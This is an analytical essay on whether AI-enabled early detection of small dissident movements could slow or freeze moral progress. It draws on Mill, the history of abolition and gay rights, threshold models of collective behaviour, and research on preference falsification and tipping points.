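# AI detection of emerging social movements and the risk of freezing moral progress

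## The argument that early detection could stop moral change

Many moral views that are now ordinary in liberal democracies, such as acceptance of same-sex relationships, were once held by small groups whose neighbours thought them wicked and whose governments could jail them. Several writers on technology and politics now argue that artificial intelligence could prevent this kind of moral change. If a government or an online platform can find such a group while it is still small, it can stop the group easily, and the change the group would have led may come much later or never.

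Here, an emerging movement is a group pressing for a change in norms or law that is still small enough for an authority to stop easily. Early detection means identifying a movement, its members or its message before the wider public knows about it. Suppression is any deliberate act that stops a movement from growing, from arresting its members to quietly showing its posts to fewer people. Moral progress is improvement in a society's moral beliefs, norms or treatment of others. People disagree about which past changes were improvements, but the argument assumes only that some of them were.

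### The argument in 2026

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, a senior research fellow at the Citizen Lab, made this argument in an essay for The Guardian in July 2026. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) uses same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana as examples. Both began as immoral and illegal, became moral but still illegal, and ended up moral and legal.

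The middle stage matters most. Opinion changed before the law did, so for years people were doing something illegal while a growing number of others decided it was fine. Schneier and Penney think this change required a counterculture with room to experiment and, eventually, to show everyone else that morality could change. They expect AI surveillance to remove that room. Computers could already log where people went and whom they called, but human analysts had to interpret what people said, and AI automates that work. They argue that much of the damage would come through the chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech or action because they think someone may be watching or may punish them.

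To the extent that surveillance chills this experimentation, they write, "social progress becomes impossible". This claim is too strong, because a partial chill should only slow progress, and it would take something close to a total chill to make progress impossible.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a more direct method. He imagines an AI powerful enough to read and understand the world's electronic communications. Its owner could use it to list everyone who disagrees with the government on any number of issues, including people who never say so outright. By looking across billions of conversations, the AI could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". Amodei also thinks AI would remove an old limit on tyranny. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their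 orders, and there are things that many people won't do.

Amodei is writing about autocracy, not moral reform, and about AI much stronger than any on sale when the essay appeared. But the argument easily extends to moral reform, because a state that can list everyone who disagrees with it can also list those who disagree about who may marry or vote.

### Where the argument comes from

Schneier made a version of this argument before AI was central to it. In *Surveillance Kills Freedom By Killing Experimentation* (2018), Schneier wrote that probably the most important argument for protecting privacy is that it allows society to progress. *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018), on Schneier's own site, describes how somebody tried marijuana and decided it wasn't really harmful, then a counterculture grew up around it, and then a social and political movement. On same-sex relationships,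 Schneier adds that being public finally beat the prejudice, but people needed privacy at the start to experiment and organise.

Five years earlier, just after the first news of the US government's PRISM surveillance programme, the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, who later created the messaging app Signal, put the point as a thought experiment. In *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, Marlinspike (2013) asks the reader to imagine that law enforcement had been 100% effective since the 1850s in Minnesota, which had just legalised same-sex marriage, and in Colorado and Washington, which had just legalised marijuana. Every offender would have expected immediate arrest and jail. Marlinspike asks how voters could have decided that marijuana should be legal if nobody had ever used it.

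Marlinspike grants that the bills behind those victories passed lawfully, but he thinks they would probably never have got that far without years of lawbreaking. He was disputing the comforting view that the victories showed citizens can win new freedoms by lawful means alone. His argument assumes that living another way changes what people want more than talking about it does. If a society lets people discuss anything but catches them whenever they act, they will go on wanting roughly what they already have.

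The thought experiment is limited in two ways. First, it considers three states in isolation, but a voter in Minnesota could also look at Massachusetts, where same-sex couples had been marrying since 2004. Second, it applies only to reforms that lift a ban. Slavery was legal and abolitionists wanted to ban it, so nobody had to break a law to find out what slavery was like. Suppressing abolitionist arguments and organisers, however, could have stopped the movement. The classic text on that kind of suppression is much older.

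John Stuart Mill published a version of this argument in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). He calls it a pleasant falsehood that truth always survives persecution, an opinion he attributes to Samuel Johnson, who held that legal penalties do truth no lasting harm and sometimes usefully suppress error. Mill says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. His examples include Savonarola, the Lollards and the Hussites. Even after Luther, he says, persecution worked wherever rulers kept it up, and they rooted Protestantism out of Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire. In his view, Christianity survived in Rome only because the persecutions were short and occasional, which left Christians long quiet periods to spread their faith.

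Mill does allow truth one advantage. An authority may suppress a true opinion many times, but over the ages somebody will generally rediscover it, until it reappears in favourable circumstances, escapes persecution, and makes "such head as to withstand all subsequent attempts to suppress it".

Mill's claim that persecution has always succeeded except where the heretics were too strong a party is weaker than it looks. Any group that survives can count as having been too strong, so it's hard to see what could refute the claim. His passage on rediscovery is better because it describes a mechanism. In that passage, truth wins through repeated attempts, which succeed because persecution has gaps. AI matters to the argument because it might close those gaps.

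Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opinion resurfaces every 20 years and has an independent 1 in 20 chance of escaping suppression each time. On average, it would need 20 attempts, or about 400 years, to escape. If better detection cut the chance to 1 in 200, the average wait would grow to 4,000 years. The opinion could still escape eventually, but nobody living with the better detection would notice the difference between that wait and permanent suppression.

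The attempts may also become rarer. Mill thought that in the England of his day social stigma did more than the courts to keep unorthodox opinions quiet. It led people to disguise their opinions rather than give them up, so heresies neither gained nor lost ground and persisted among a few studious people. Mill was describing a chilling effect more than a century and a half before Schneier and Penney's essay, and in his account it kept opinion from changing without any detection.

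### Slowing, freezing and lock-in

Writers on this subject often conflate three outcomes that differ greatly in how bad they are and in what it would take to show them.

Slowing moral change means that a new view still spreads, but later than it otherwise would have. Minnesota may be an example. Marlinspike notes that its sodomy laws effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001, yet the state legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. The laws didn't prevent the change, but they may well have delayed it, and such a delay greatly harms the people who live through it.

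Freezing is a state in which new moral views can no longer spread enough to change a society's norms. Protestantism in Spain is an example, if Mill is right that persistent persecution kept the new doctrine from taking hold. The freeze lasted a long time but ended, and Spanish law now protects Protestant worship.

Value lock-in is a point after which the values held by the powerful are very unlikely to change for a very long time. There is no clear historical example, so the illustrations are hypothetical. Amodei describes a totalitarian state that has powerful AI and whose people cannot escape the state.

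### The argument in five premises

None of the writers above sets out the argument step by step. The version assembled here from their work has five premises, and each faces a serious objection.

1. **Much moral progress has depended on movements that began as small, unpopular minorities.** Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of the dangers of AI, cite the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and environmental protection. In each case, they say, reformers had to shift existing power through social movements, democratic processes or occasionally revolution. The main objection is that the movements may get credit for changes that economic growth, new technology or ordinary majority politics would have brought about anyway.

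2. **Such movements are easiest to stop while they are small.** This is Mill's point about parties that grow too strong to persecute. Social scientists have since added a reason, the participation threshold, which is the number of others who must already be taking part before a given person will join: if the first few people never act, those who were waiting for them never act either. Against this stands a modern form of Johnson's view, that suppression often fails and sometimes backfires by handing a movement martyrs and publicity.

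3. **AI lets states and platforms find these movements while they are small.** Marlinspike observed in 2013 that tracking a suspect used to take an officer assigned to follow that person, whereas mobile phones now report almost everyone's location to a handful of companies. AI extends the saving to reading. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that text classification and the mapping of social networks, which anyone can now get from an ordinary language model, already form parts of working state surveillance systems. But finding a known dissident is easier than spotting a movement that barely exists, and because such movements are rare and sound much like ordinary grumbling, a detector may raise far more false alarms than true ones.

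4. **Those able to do so will use the ability against reform movements, by design, by error or through fear.** Design is the obvious route, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* speaks of "anticipatory repression", in which surveillance feeds predictive policing. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but next about democracies that are competitive in AI, because tools that need so few people to run them could slip past the usual safeguards. AI companies are on the list too, which Amodei admits is awkward for the head of one.

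Early detection could also stop moral change by mistake, without hostile intent. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers "perfect enforcement", under which AI agents discover and penalise even the smallest offence. This could end civil disobedience and punish people who want to challenge a law before a court has heard them. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Lecture I* (2024), counts the possibility of disobeying among law's accidental virtues, and an enforcer could destroy it simply by doing the job well. Schneier and Penney describe a third route, fear, which affects even people whom no official has ever singled out. The objection to these arguments is that society can choose a different outcome, because voters, courts and legislatures can forbid these uses. Schneier and Penney themselves call for bans on facial recognition and stronger privacy law.

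5. **No other source of change will make up the loss, and the condition will last.** Grey and Segerie assert that moral progress stops once power structures become permanently entrenched, which is close to true by definition; the hard part is showing that entrenchment would be permanent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) supplies one reason to expect it to last. Governments have always depended on soldiers and police who come from the population and can refuse orders, and AI weakens that dependence while perhaps letting a state predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on institutions. Amodei adds that rivalry between states wouldn't help, since several AI powers could hold each other in check abroad while each represses its own people at home. The main objection is that change has other ways in, because people rediscover suppressed ideas, borrow them from abroad, and can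 use AI to organise as well as to police. On that last possibility the Ash Center's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025) is not very encouraging: civil society groups, with some exceptions, have been slow to plan or train for using AI to their own benefit.

Parts of the argument could survive even if some of its premises are false. If AI turns out to be bad at spotting young movements, reformers may still go quiet, because people who believe in the detector will behave as though it works. An inaccurate detector might even frighten more people than a precise one, since nobody could be confident of staying off its list. If ideas can still come in from abroad or resurface a generation later, the first four premises support only the conclusion that moral change would be delayed. Concluding that it would freeze also requires the fifth premise. Lock-in requires that premise to hold for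 a very long time, possibly everywhere at once, which is much harder to establish than anything Mill claimed about Spain.

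## Whether small dissident movements drive moral progress

The argument's first premise is that much moral progress has depended on movements that began as small, unpopular minorities. Testing this requires a way to tell which moral changes were progress. People's own approval is a poor guide, because those changes shaped their values. A slaveholder in 1750, for example, could have looked back and seen steady moral improvement.

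### Judging progress without assuming the answer

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes judging a change in norms by how it came about instead of where it ended up. If a society changed its norms because it learned something, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. The Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) compares this approach to science.

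Anderson describes two ways a society can learn. One is to reduce bias. People who profit from a practice are bad judges of it, especially if they are powerful enough to ignore complaints, so forcing them to answer complaints removes a source of error. The other is to run experiments in living, which means trying a new arrangement and seeing how well it works.

Her main example is the period after slavery ended. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour. Freed people fought over the terms, and she argues that they won more freedom than moral argument alone would have led many white abolitionists to grant them.

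People can read the same experiment differently. Planters had predicted that little work would get done without slavery, and the historian Christopher Leslie Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that they turned out to be largely right. Free labour often disappointed when judged by sugar output, but a family that had left the plantation to farm its own plot would have judged it differently. Anderson's answer is that everyone affected should help to design and interpret the experiment. That is sensible, but it is also a moral rule that a slaveholder would have rejected. Her method therefore still relies on a modest moral assumption, that people who live under a rule have something to teach others about it.

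In *Making Space for Justice*, Michele Moody-Adams thinks social movements do much of the moral learning, which she calls "engaged moral inquiry". A movement has to persuade people that a familiar state of affairs is unjust, and that a reasonable remedy exists and is politically possible. In her view, movements have also taught philosophers that justice requires compassion as well as respect, a combination that the standard moral theories never adequately understood.

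Some movements teach people the wrong things. Moody-Adams says regressive movements often start as a backlash to progressive ones and feed on panic and fear. Anderson, in *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), suggests asking whether a movement is speaking truth to power. I doubt either test would reliably identify such movements in advance, since frightened people are sometimes right and xenophobes also say they are standing up to an elite.

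In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell study one kind of progress, the extension of moral concern to more people and other beings. They argue that humans evolved a capacity for both inclusion and exclusion, rather than a fixed tribalism, and that their surroundings bring out one or the other. Disease, physical danger and fierce competition between groups favour exclusion, while security allows concern to spread. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good, and add that a society can lose its gains if harsh conditions return.

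On this account, a movement with an excellent case will probably fail in a frightened society, and the case may not win later either. Buchanan and Powell say the trend towards inclusion is not inevitable and perhaps not even probable. Hanno Sauer is more optimistic. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he says that social change is biased towards improvement, and that movements are one of several drivers, alongside technology, larger societies and new knowledge. If Sauer is right, a society that lost its movements would still have other ways to improve.

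### How Britain came to abolish slavery

The abolition of slavery is the usual test case, because the record is unusually good and almost everyone now agrees that it was progress.

Moral objections to slavery are very old. Brown told 80,000 Hours that late Roman and early medieval legal thinkers regarded slavery as contrary to nature, and that in the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered. But Brown knows of no organised movement to end slavery itself before the eighteenth century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he attributes this to the wide gap between holding a moral view and acting on it. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks is unethical but people continue to do.

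The Quakers, a Protestant group that began in England in the mid-seventeenth century, were the first community to question slavery consistently. Many Quakers owned slaves, but from the 1680s some of them argued that slavery violated their commitments to peace and simplicity. Quakers had no priesthood that could declare this view unorthodox, so the dissenters kept making their case.

Where Quaker critics of slavery lived also mattered. In Pennsylvania and New Jersey, enslaved people usually made up 5 or 10 per cent of the population, so a critic of slavery wasn't proposing to overturn the whole economy. Barbados, a sugar colony, also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, and some of them objected to slaveholding too, but their opponents quickly silenced them and no antislavery tradition developed there. Quaker dissent arose in both places but grew only where it wasn't suppressed.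 This is the closest the history comes to a controlled comparison, though an imperfect one, since Barbados differed from Pennsylvania in many other ways.

By the 1760s and 1770s, Quakers in Pennsylvania were telling members to give up their slaves or leave. At this stage they mostly wanted to settle what it meant to be a Quaker. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker, took the cause to non-Quakers by sending pamphlets and books across the colonies and to England.

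The American Revolution gave Benezet an opening. Colonists were claiming natural rights against Parliament, and he asked about the natural rights of the people they had enslaved. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but both had started to treat slavery as someone's fault rather than as how the world worked, so opposing it became a way to show virtue.

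Rich Quakers in London at first refused to lobby Parliament, for fear of drawing attention to themselves. They petitioned it in 1783, but Parliament quickly dismissed the petition. In 1787 twelve men founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London. Nine were Quakers, according to *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Valentín Figueroa and Vasiliki Fouka, 2023). Thomas Clarkson, an Anglican in his twenties, made the campaign his life's work, and Brown considers him its most important figure.

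The British abolitionist campaign grew quickly. In 1788 a petition from Manchester carried 11,000 signatures, about a fifth of the town's population. Parliament received at least 12,124 petitions against the slave trade and slavery between 1778 and 1833, and in 1833 about a fifth of British men over 15 signed one. Anderson credits the British abolitionists with inventing the modern social movement, with its local chapters, committees, slogans and reports on how legislators voted.

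The campaign also changed the minds of people who had seen slavery up close. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, an account of one of Anderson's lectures, describes John Newton, a deeply religious man who had taken part in the slave trade without moral scruples. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge it.

Even so, the abolitionists did not control when they won. William Pitt, the prime minister, died in 1806, and the short-lived ministry that followed happened to include several long-standing opponents of the slave trade. Parliament abolished the trade, though not slavery, in 1807. The Reform Act of 1832, passed for unrelated reasons, widened the franchise and weakened the slaveholders' allies in Parliament, which passed the abolition act in 1833. That act paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and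 made the enslaved serve as apprentices until 1838. The movement contributed by staying organised and ready for nearly fifty years, until political conditions favoured abolition.

This history only partly fits the first premise. The movement started small, but Brown points out that most people in Britain lost nothing by opposing slavery, and by the time the petitions were circulating, opposing it was popular. People in the sugar colonies who objected to slavery took much greater risks.

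### Whether abolition would have come anyway

Brown thinks the rise of an organised movement was the unlikely step in ending slavery. Once abolitionists were contesting slavery in every generation, he considers some legislative victory far more likely. Without them, he thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. He knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up because it had become unprofitable.

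The episode notes for 80,000 Hours add that if abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent abolitionist movements, but only one lasted. However, industrialisation also began only once, in the same country and at about the same time, so one would expect abolitionism to be rare whether it was a fluke or industrialisation caused it.

The historian Eric Williams made the most famous economic argument for why Britain abolished slavery in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped pay for early British industry. As manufacturing grew much larger than the sugar trade, the protected colonies became a burden, and the middle classes turned against them.

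Later historians' calculations weakened the simple version of this argument. Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain abolished the slave trade against its own economic interest. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that Britain's efforts against slavery cost about 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Williams's claim that wealth from slavery helped early industry has held up better.

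Figueroa and Fouka offer a stronger economic explanation. They argue that industry mattered because it gave power to people who had little stake in slavery and held liberal values. They studied petitions from 9,134 parishes and predicted where industry would grow from coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills, since antislavery feeling could not have caused either. Parishes that industrialised sent more petitions. Manufacturers were the largest group of identifiable signatories on a Manchester petition of 1806, and they signed earlier than others. In Parliament, industrialists were more likely to vote against the slaveholders. Only one manufacturer MP had links to plantations, compared with 30 per cent of MPs with merchant interests.

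This is good evidence that industrialisation helped abolitionism to spread, but much weaker evidence that it would have produced abolitionism without the Quakers. Among the prominent men of 1787, being a Quaker was the only trait that predicted joining the abolition society better than being a manufacturer did, and Figueroa and Fouka credit Quaker activists with starting the movement. Their data show where an existing campaign found support, so they cannot establish that Manchester's manufacturers would have started one of their own.

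The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel offer a broader explanation. They find that as countries become richer, safer and better educated, their people care more about individual freedom and less about traditional authority. When the host of 80,000 Hours asked Brown whether he gave any weight to this style of argument, he answered "Not at all". The wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, he said, and so was Rome. But Inglehart's theory concerns the security of ordinary people, and a Roman senator's riches are little evidence of that. Brown's examples refute the idea that wealth makes the wealthy kind, but not the idea that a mostly secure and educated population would eventually have turned against slavery. That idea has never been fairly tested, because slavery was illegal almost everywhere before such populations were common.

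Enslaved people had also been fighting slavery long before abolitionists formed a committee in London. In 1791 they revolted in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. Under pressure from the revolt, France abolished slavery in 1794. Napoleon restored it in 1802, but the rebels won and founded Haiti in 1804. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people revolted in Jamaica. The colonial authorities executed more than 300 of them, and Parliament passed its abolition act less than two years later.

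Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force is too strong. Haiti is a counterexample, and Pennsylvania also passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, seven years before the London committee existed. Slave revolts are a competing explanation to enlightened British campaigning, but they still support the first premise, because a slave conspiracy is a small, illegal movement that has good reason to fear early detection.

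Brown's case is strongest on timing. It is hard to believe that Parliament would have acted in 1807 or 1833 without the campaign. We can only guess whether somebody else would have started one by 1900, and Brown's confidence varies. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes were very unlikely, but told Asterisk that he wasn't calling abolition unlikely or highly contingent, only denying that it was a natural part of modernisation.

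### Decriminalising homosexuality after 1945

The gay rights movement fits the picture of a despised minority much better than British abolitionism does. In 1950 every American state had a law against sodomy, and in England any sexual act between men was a crime. People who organised could lose their jobs or be imprisoned.

In England, though, the establishment did much of the work of legal reform. In 1954, after several well-publicised trials, the government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden to review the law. Peter Wildeblood, a journalist who had gone to prison for homosexual offences that year, gave evidence to it. In 1957 the committee recommended legalising private sexual acts between consenting adult men. The Homosexual Law Reform Society, which formed the next year to press for this change, relied heavily on eminent supporters, and its secretary for most of the 1960s worked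 under a pseudonym. In 1967 Parliament legalised such acts in England and Wales for men aged 21 and over. The Gay Liberation Front, a much more confrontational movement, did not reach London until 1970.

Harry Hay and a few friends founded the Mattachine Society in Los Angeles in 1950, organising it in secret cells to protect its members. In 1952 the police arrested one of the founders, Dale Jennings, for soliciting. He admitted in court to being homosexual but denied the charge. The jury could not agree, and the publicity helped the society grow. The federal government dismissed the astronomer Frank Kameny for homosexuality in 1957. He spent years fighting its ban on employing gay people, which the Civil Service Commission dropped in 1975.

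In 1961, Illinois became the first state to repeal its sodomy law, as part of a general revision of its criminal code. The revision drew on a model code by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and no mass movement had demanded it. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down the sodomy laws that remained in 13 states.

This is a serious problem for the first premise, because lawyers and legislators could apparently have done most of the legal work on their own. Similar reforms also came at similar times in countries with very different movements. Canada and West Germany, for example, both decriminalised sex between men in 1969. That pattern suggests a common cause, plausibly growing security or education.

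Legal reform did not immediately bring acceptance, however. France dropped its law against sodomy in 1791, but French society despised homosexuality for well over a century afterward. In the United States, acceptance came mostly after 1990. Figueroa and Fouka cite surveys in which the share of Americans who approved of same-sex relations rose from 20 per cent in 1990 to 60 per cent in 2020.

Anderson attributes this change largely to the movement's strategy of coming out, which showed people that relatives, friends and colleagues they already loved and trusted were gay. Her interview includes the story of Justice Lewis Powell, who told one of his clerks that he didn't know any gay people, unaware that the clerk was gay. Powell cast the deciding vote to uphold Georgia's sodomy law in 1986 and later said he had probably been wrong.

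Coming out needed a movement because it was dangerous to do alone. It also needed an earlier period when people could meet without being exposed, as Schneier argued. Rising security may explain why Americans were ready to change their minds, but they still had to find out that they knew gay people. Brown thinks the civil rights movement also made gay rights more likely, much as antislavery had done for women's rights.

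### The movements that history forgets

All of this evidence has a selection problem. Historians study abolition and gay rights because these movements won. To know how much moral progress depends on small movements, one would also need to count the ones that failed and the moral changes that happened without any movement. Some failed movements left little record because the authorities crushed them so early.

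Some explanations of moral change do not start with campaigners, though they do not rule out a role for them. Sauer cites research that describes household appliances such as the washing machine as "engines of liberation" for women because they freed time for paid work. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah attributes the end of duelling in Britain to a shift in ideas of honour.

Small movements have also made the world much worse, so a movement's initial size does not show whether it will be a good one. Mussolini's Fascists won fewer than 5,000 votes in Milan in 1919, and he was prime minister three years later.

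So the first premise needs weakening. Small dissident groups have been essential to the timing of some very important moral changes. Without them, abolition might have come several generations later. The decriminalisation of homosexuality in rich democracies would more likely have been delayed by years or decades, which for many gay people would have meant the rest of their lives. The word "much" in the premise is harder to defend, because nobody has counted the movements that failed or the changes that needed no movement.

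## Why small movements are easy to stop

The argument's second premise is that an authority can stop a movement most easily while it is small. One reason is that ten people are easier to arrest than ten thousand. Social scientists have found a less obvious reason, that a movement's eventual size can depend on one or two of its earliest members.

### One missing person

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models how individual willingness to riot turns into a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before the benefits of joining exceed the drawbacks for that person. Joining becomes less risky as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Granovetter thought the same model could describe strikes, voting and migration. It also fits moral movements fairly well, since signing a petition or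 coming out as gay is safer when many others have already done it.

Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

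Now suppose the police arrest the person with threshold 1 beforehand. One person still breaks the window, but the next most willing person will join only after seeing two rioters, so no one else joins. (Granovetter replaces the person with threshold 1 with a second person with threshold 2, which has the same effect.) He imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

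Suppose each person in a crowd will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on, with one person at each. If the police arrest the person with threshold 60, the 60 people with thresholds from 0 to 59 all riot, but the person with threshold 61 doesn't join, and neither does anyone with a higher threshold. One arrest always stops the spread in this crowd, but how far it gets first depends on who is arrested. An officer who picked someone at random would keep about half the crowd from rioting on average. An officer who knew everyone's threshold could stop almost all of them by arresting the person with threshold 1, but that person hasn't done anything yet, so the officer would need to know what they would do.

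Real movements usually have more than one person at each level of commitment. Suppose the crowd has two people at each threshold from 0 to 49. If the police arrest any one person, the other 99 still join. For example, arresting one of the two people with threshold 1 leaves three people with thresholds of 0 or 1, which is enough to bring in the pair with threshold 2.

In this second crowd, stopping the spread takes more arrests as the movement grows. If the police step in when two people are acting, they need to arrest both. With ten people acting, they need six arrests, because that leaves four active and the next person won't join until five are. With 40 acting, they need 21. This assumes that those still free carry on and that the arrests don't change anyone's threshold.

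That last assumption is doubtful, because a greater risk of being caught raises thresholds. If everyone's threshold rises by one, nobody has a threshold of 0, and neither crowd does anything. Having two people at every level doesn't prevent this. The authority can have this effect without arresting anybody, so long as people believe that it might.

Small movements also fail without police intervention. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where 1 per cent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent. About 37 per cent of these crowds contain no instigator, and about another 14 per cent contain one instigator but nobody willing to join that person, so roughly half produce at most one rioter. A state that watched every gathering could easily credit its police with stopping movements that failed by chance.

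The model's main weakness is that everyone in it follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a small chance of acting too early or holding back too long, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent. They tested this on a case that Granovetter had found especially unstable, in which thresholds follow a bell curve around 25 and a tiny change in their spread can turn a riot of about six people into one of nearly everyone. Without errors, the riot spread to nearly everyone in only a quarter of the simulated groups of 100. With errors, it did so in every group within about 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody joined before their threshold was met.

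This is a serious objection to the story of the one missing person, at least for larger groups. Groups of 1,000 became predictable after only about ten rounds. Groups of ten remained very unpredictable even after 100 rounds, because they had bigger gaps and fewer people who might bridge them. Errors also started some movements that had too few instigators, so a list of known radicals would miss some of the people who matter. However, the simulations don't include police. In a closely watched society, someone who acted too early might be jailed before anyone could follow.

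### Dissent that nobody can see

In the threshold model, people can see how many others are acting but not how many would like to. The economist Timur Kuran used this gap in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why major revolutions take people by surprise. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means that social or political pressure leads people to express views in public that they don't hold in private.

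Because almost everyone appears loyal, each secret critic has reason to feel nearly alone. Private opposition can grow for years while public opposition stays close to zero. Then some minor event makes the opposition look slightly bigger, the boldest critics speak up, others follow, and a government that had seemed unshakeable loses its support.

Revolutions often surprise the participants as much as the rulers. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, and the tsar fell within two months. The people who brought down communist governments across eastern Europe in 1989 hadn't expected the collapse either. They had hidden how much they disliked their governments, which misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising.

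People also dislike falsifying their preferences. Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that doing so is a burden, though how heavy a burden varies from person to person. This helps explain why they may stop quickly once stopping seems safe.

Moral opinions can stay hidden in the same way. Someone who privately sees nothing wrong with having a gay neighbour may still laugh at anti-gay jokes at work, and the colleagues who laugh too may feel the same.

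Kuran's theory suggests that early suppression is less effective against a movement whose views a large majority already holds in private. Jailing the movement's few visible members doesn't change what the majority thinks, and the next small event could set the movement off. Suppression would work better against a movement whose views few people share even in private, because it also stops the movement from persuading others. Abolitionism in a sugar colony was probably such a movement.

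Surveillance could also let governments, but not their citizens, see a movement coming. Until now, preference falsification has kept rulers nearly as ignorant as their subjects of how widespread dissent is. A government that could read private messages would know how many people secretly disagreed with it, while each of those people would still feel alone, so it could act before open protest began. But people who suspect that the government reads their messages may hide their views there too, which would leave the government knowing less and its critics even more isolated. A government that discovers most of its citizens disagree with it may also give way, and the reform would then happen with hardly any movement.

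### How large a minority needs to be

Models like these can show that tipping points are possible, but finding one in a real population is harder because researchers can't usually vary the size of a dissident minority. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) got around this by creating a convention from scratch. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how big the group was, but each group soon settled on a single name.

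The researchers then added a few people whom they had told to keep using a different name. In five groups this committed minority was smaller than 25 per cent, and it failed every time. By the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name, and the players who had switched earlier had gone back. In the other five groups the minority was between 25 and 31 per cent, and each time most of the other players adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

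Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent tipping point isn't universal. Their model puts it lower when people have short memories and slightly higher when people are attached to the old convention. The players in their experiment had no moral objection to either name and didn't risk jail for using the wrong one. The committed players were also following instructions, so they never got tired or frightened. People in a real minority under pressure do, so their group might need to be larger.

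Small movements may win partly because people conform mostly to those around them, and a movement can have a quarter of a local group behind it while its share of the whole population is still small. In a group of 24 people, a quarter is six. Quaker critics of slavery were a tiny share of the British Atlantic world but a much larger share of some Pennsylvania meetings, where they could win first and then try elsewhere. An authority that wanted to stop such a movement would target the places where it was locally strong, and removing one or two people from a group of 24 might be enough.

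The best-known figure for movements is much lower, at 3.5 per cent of the population. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Erica Chenoweth, 2024) explains the claim that no government has withstood a challenge by that share of its population during a peak event, usually a mass demonstration. The claim comes from a dataset that Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, built with Maria Stephan. It originally covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006.

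Chenoweth calls the 3.5 per cent rule a tendency rather than a law. She reports that a nonviolent movement in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 although more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) adds Brunei as a second failure. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5 per cent.

Chenoweth's figure is compatible with the experiment's 25 per cent because it counts only the people in the street on one occasion, who are usually a small part of a movement's support. Commons Library, an online collection for activists, also reports Chenoweth's warning that the rule may not apply to reform movements, since the campaigns in the data were trying to overthrow governments or win independence.

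The most important limit for the second premise is that, according to Harvard Magazine, the researchers counted only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants. A movement that the police broke up when it had 30 members isn't in the dataset, so we can't use the rule to estimate how often that happens. The rule does give some evidence about the other half of the premise, that large movements are hard to stop. One reason they are hard to stop is that police and soldiers know people in large crowds. In 2000, Serbian officers ignored an order to fire on demonstrators in Belgrade, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin.

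### How long a suppressed idea has to wait

If attempts to start a movement arise at an average rate of r per year, and each independently has probability p of growing too big to stop, the average wait for the first success is 1/(r × p) years. The earlier calculation about Mill's rediscovered truths, in which better detection lengthened the wait from 400 years to 4,000, is one case of this formula.

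The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Attempts per century | Chance that each one escapes | Average wait | Chance of a success within a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25% | 100 years | 68% |
| 4 | 1% | 2,500 years | 4% |
| 2 | 1% | 5,000 years | 2% |
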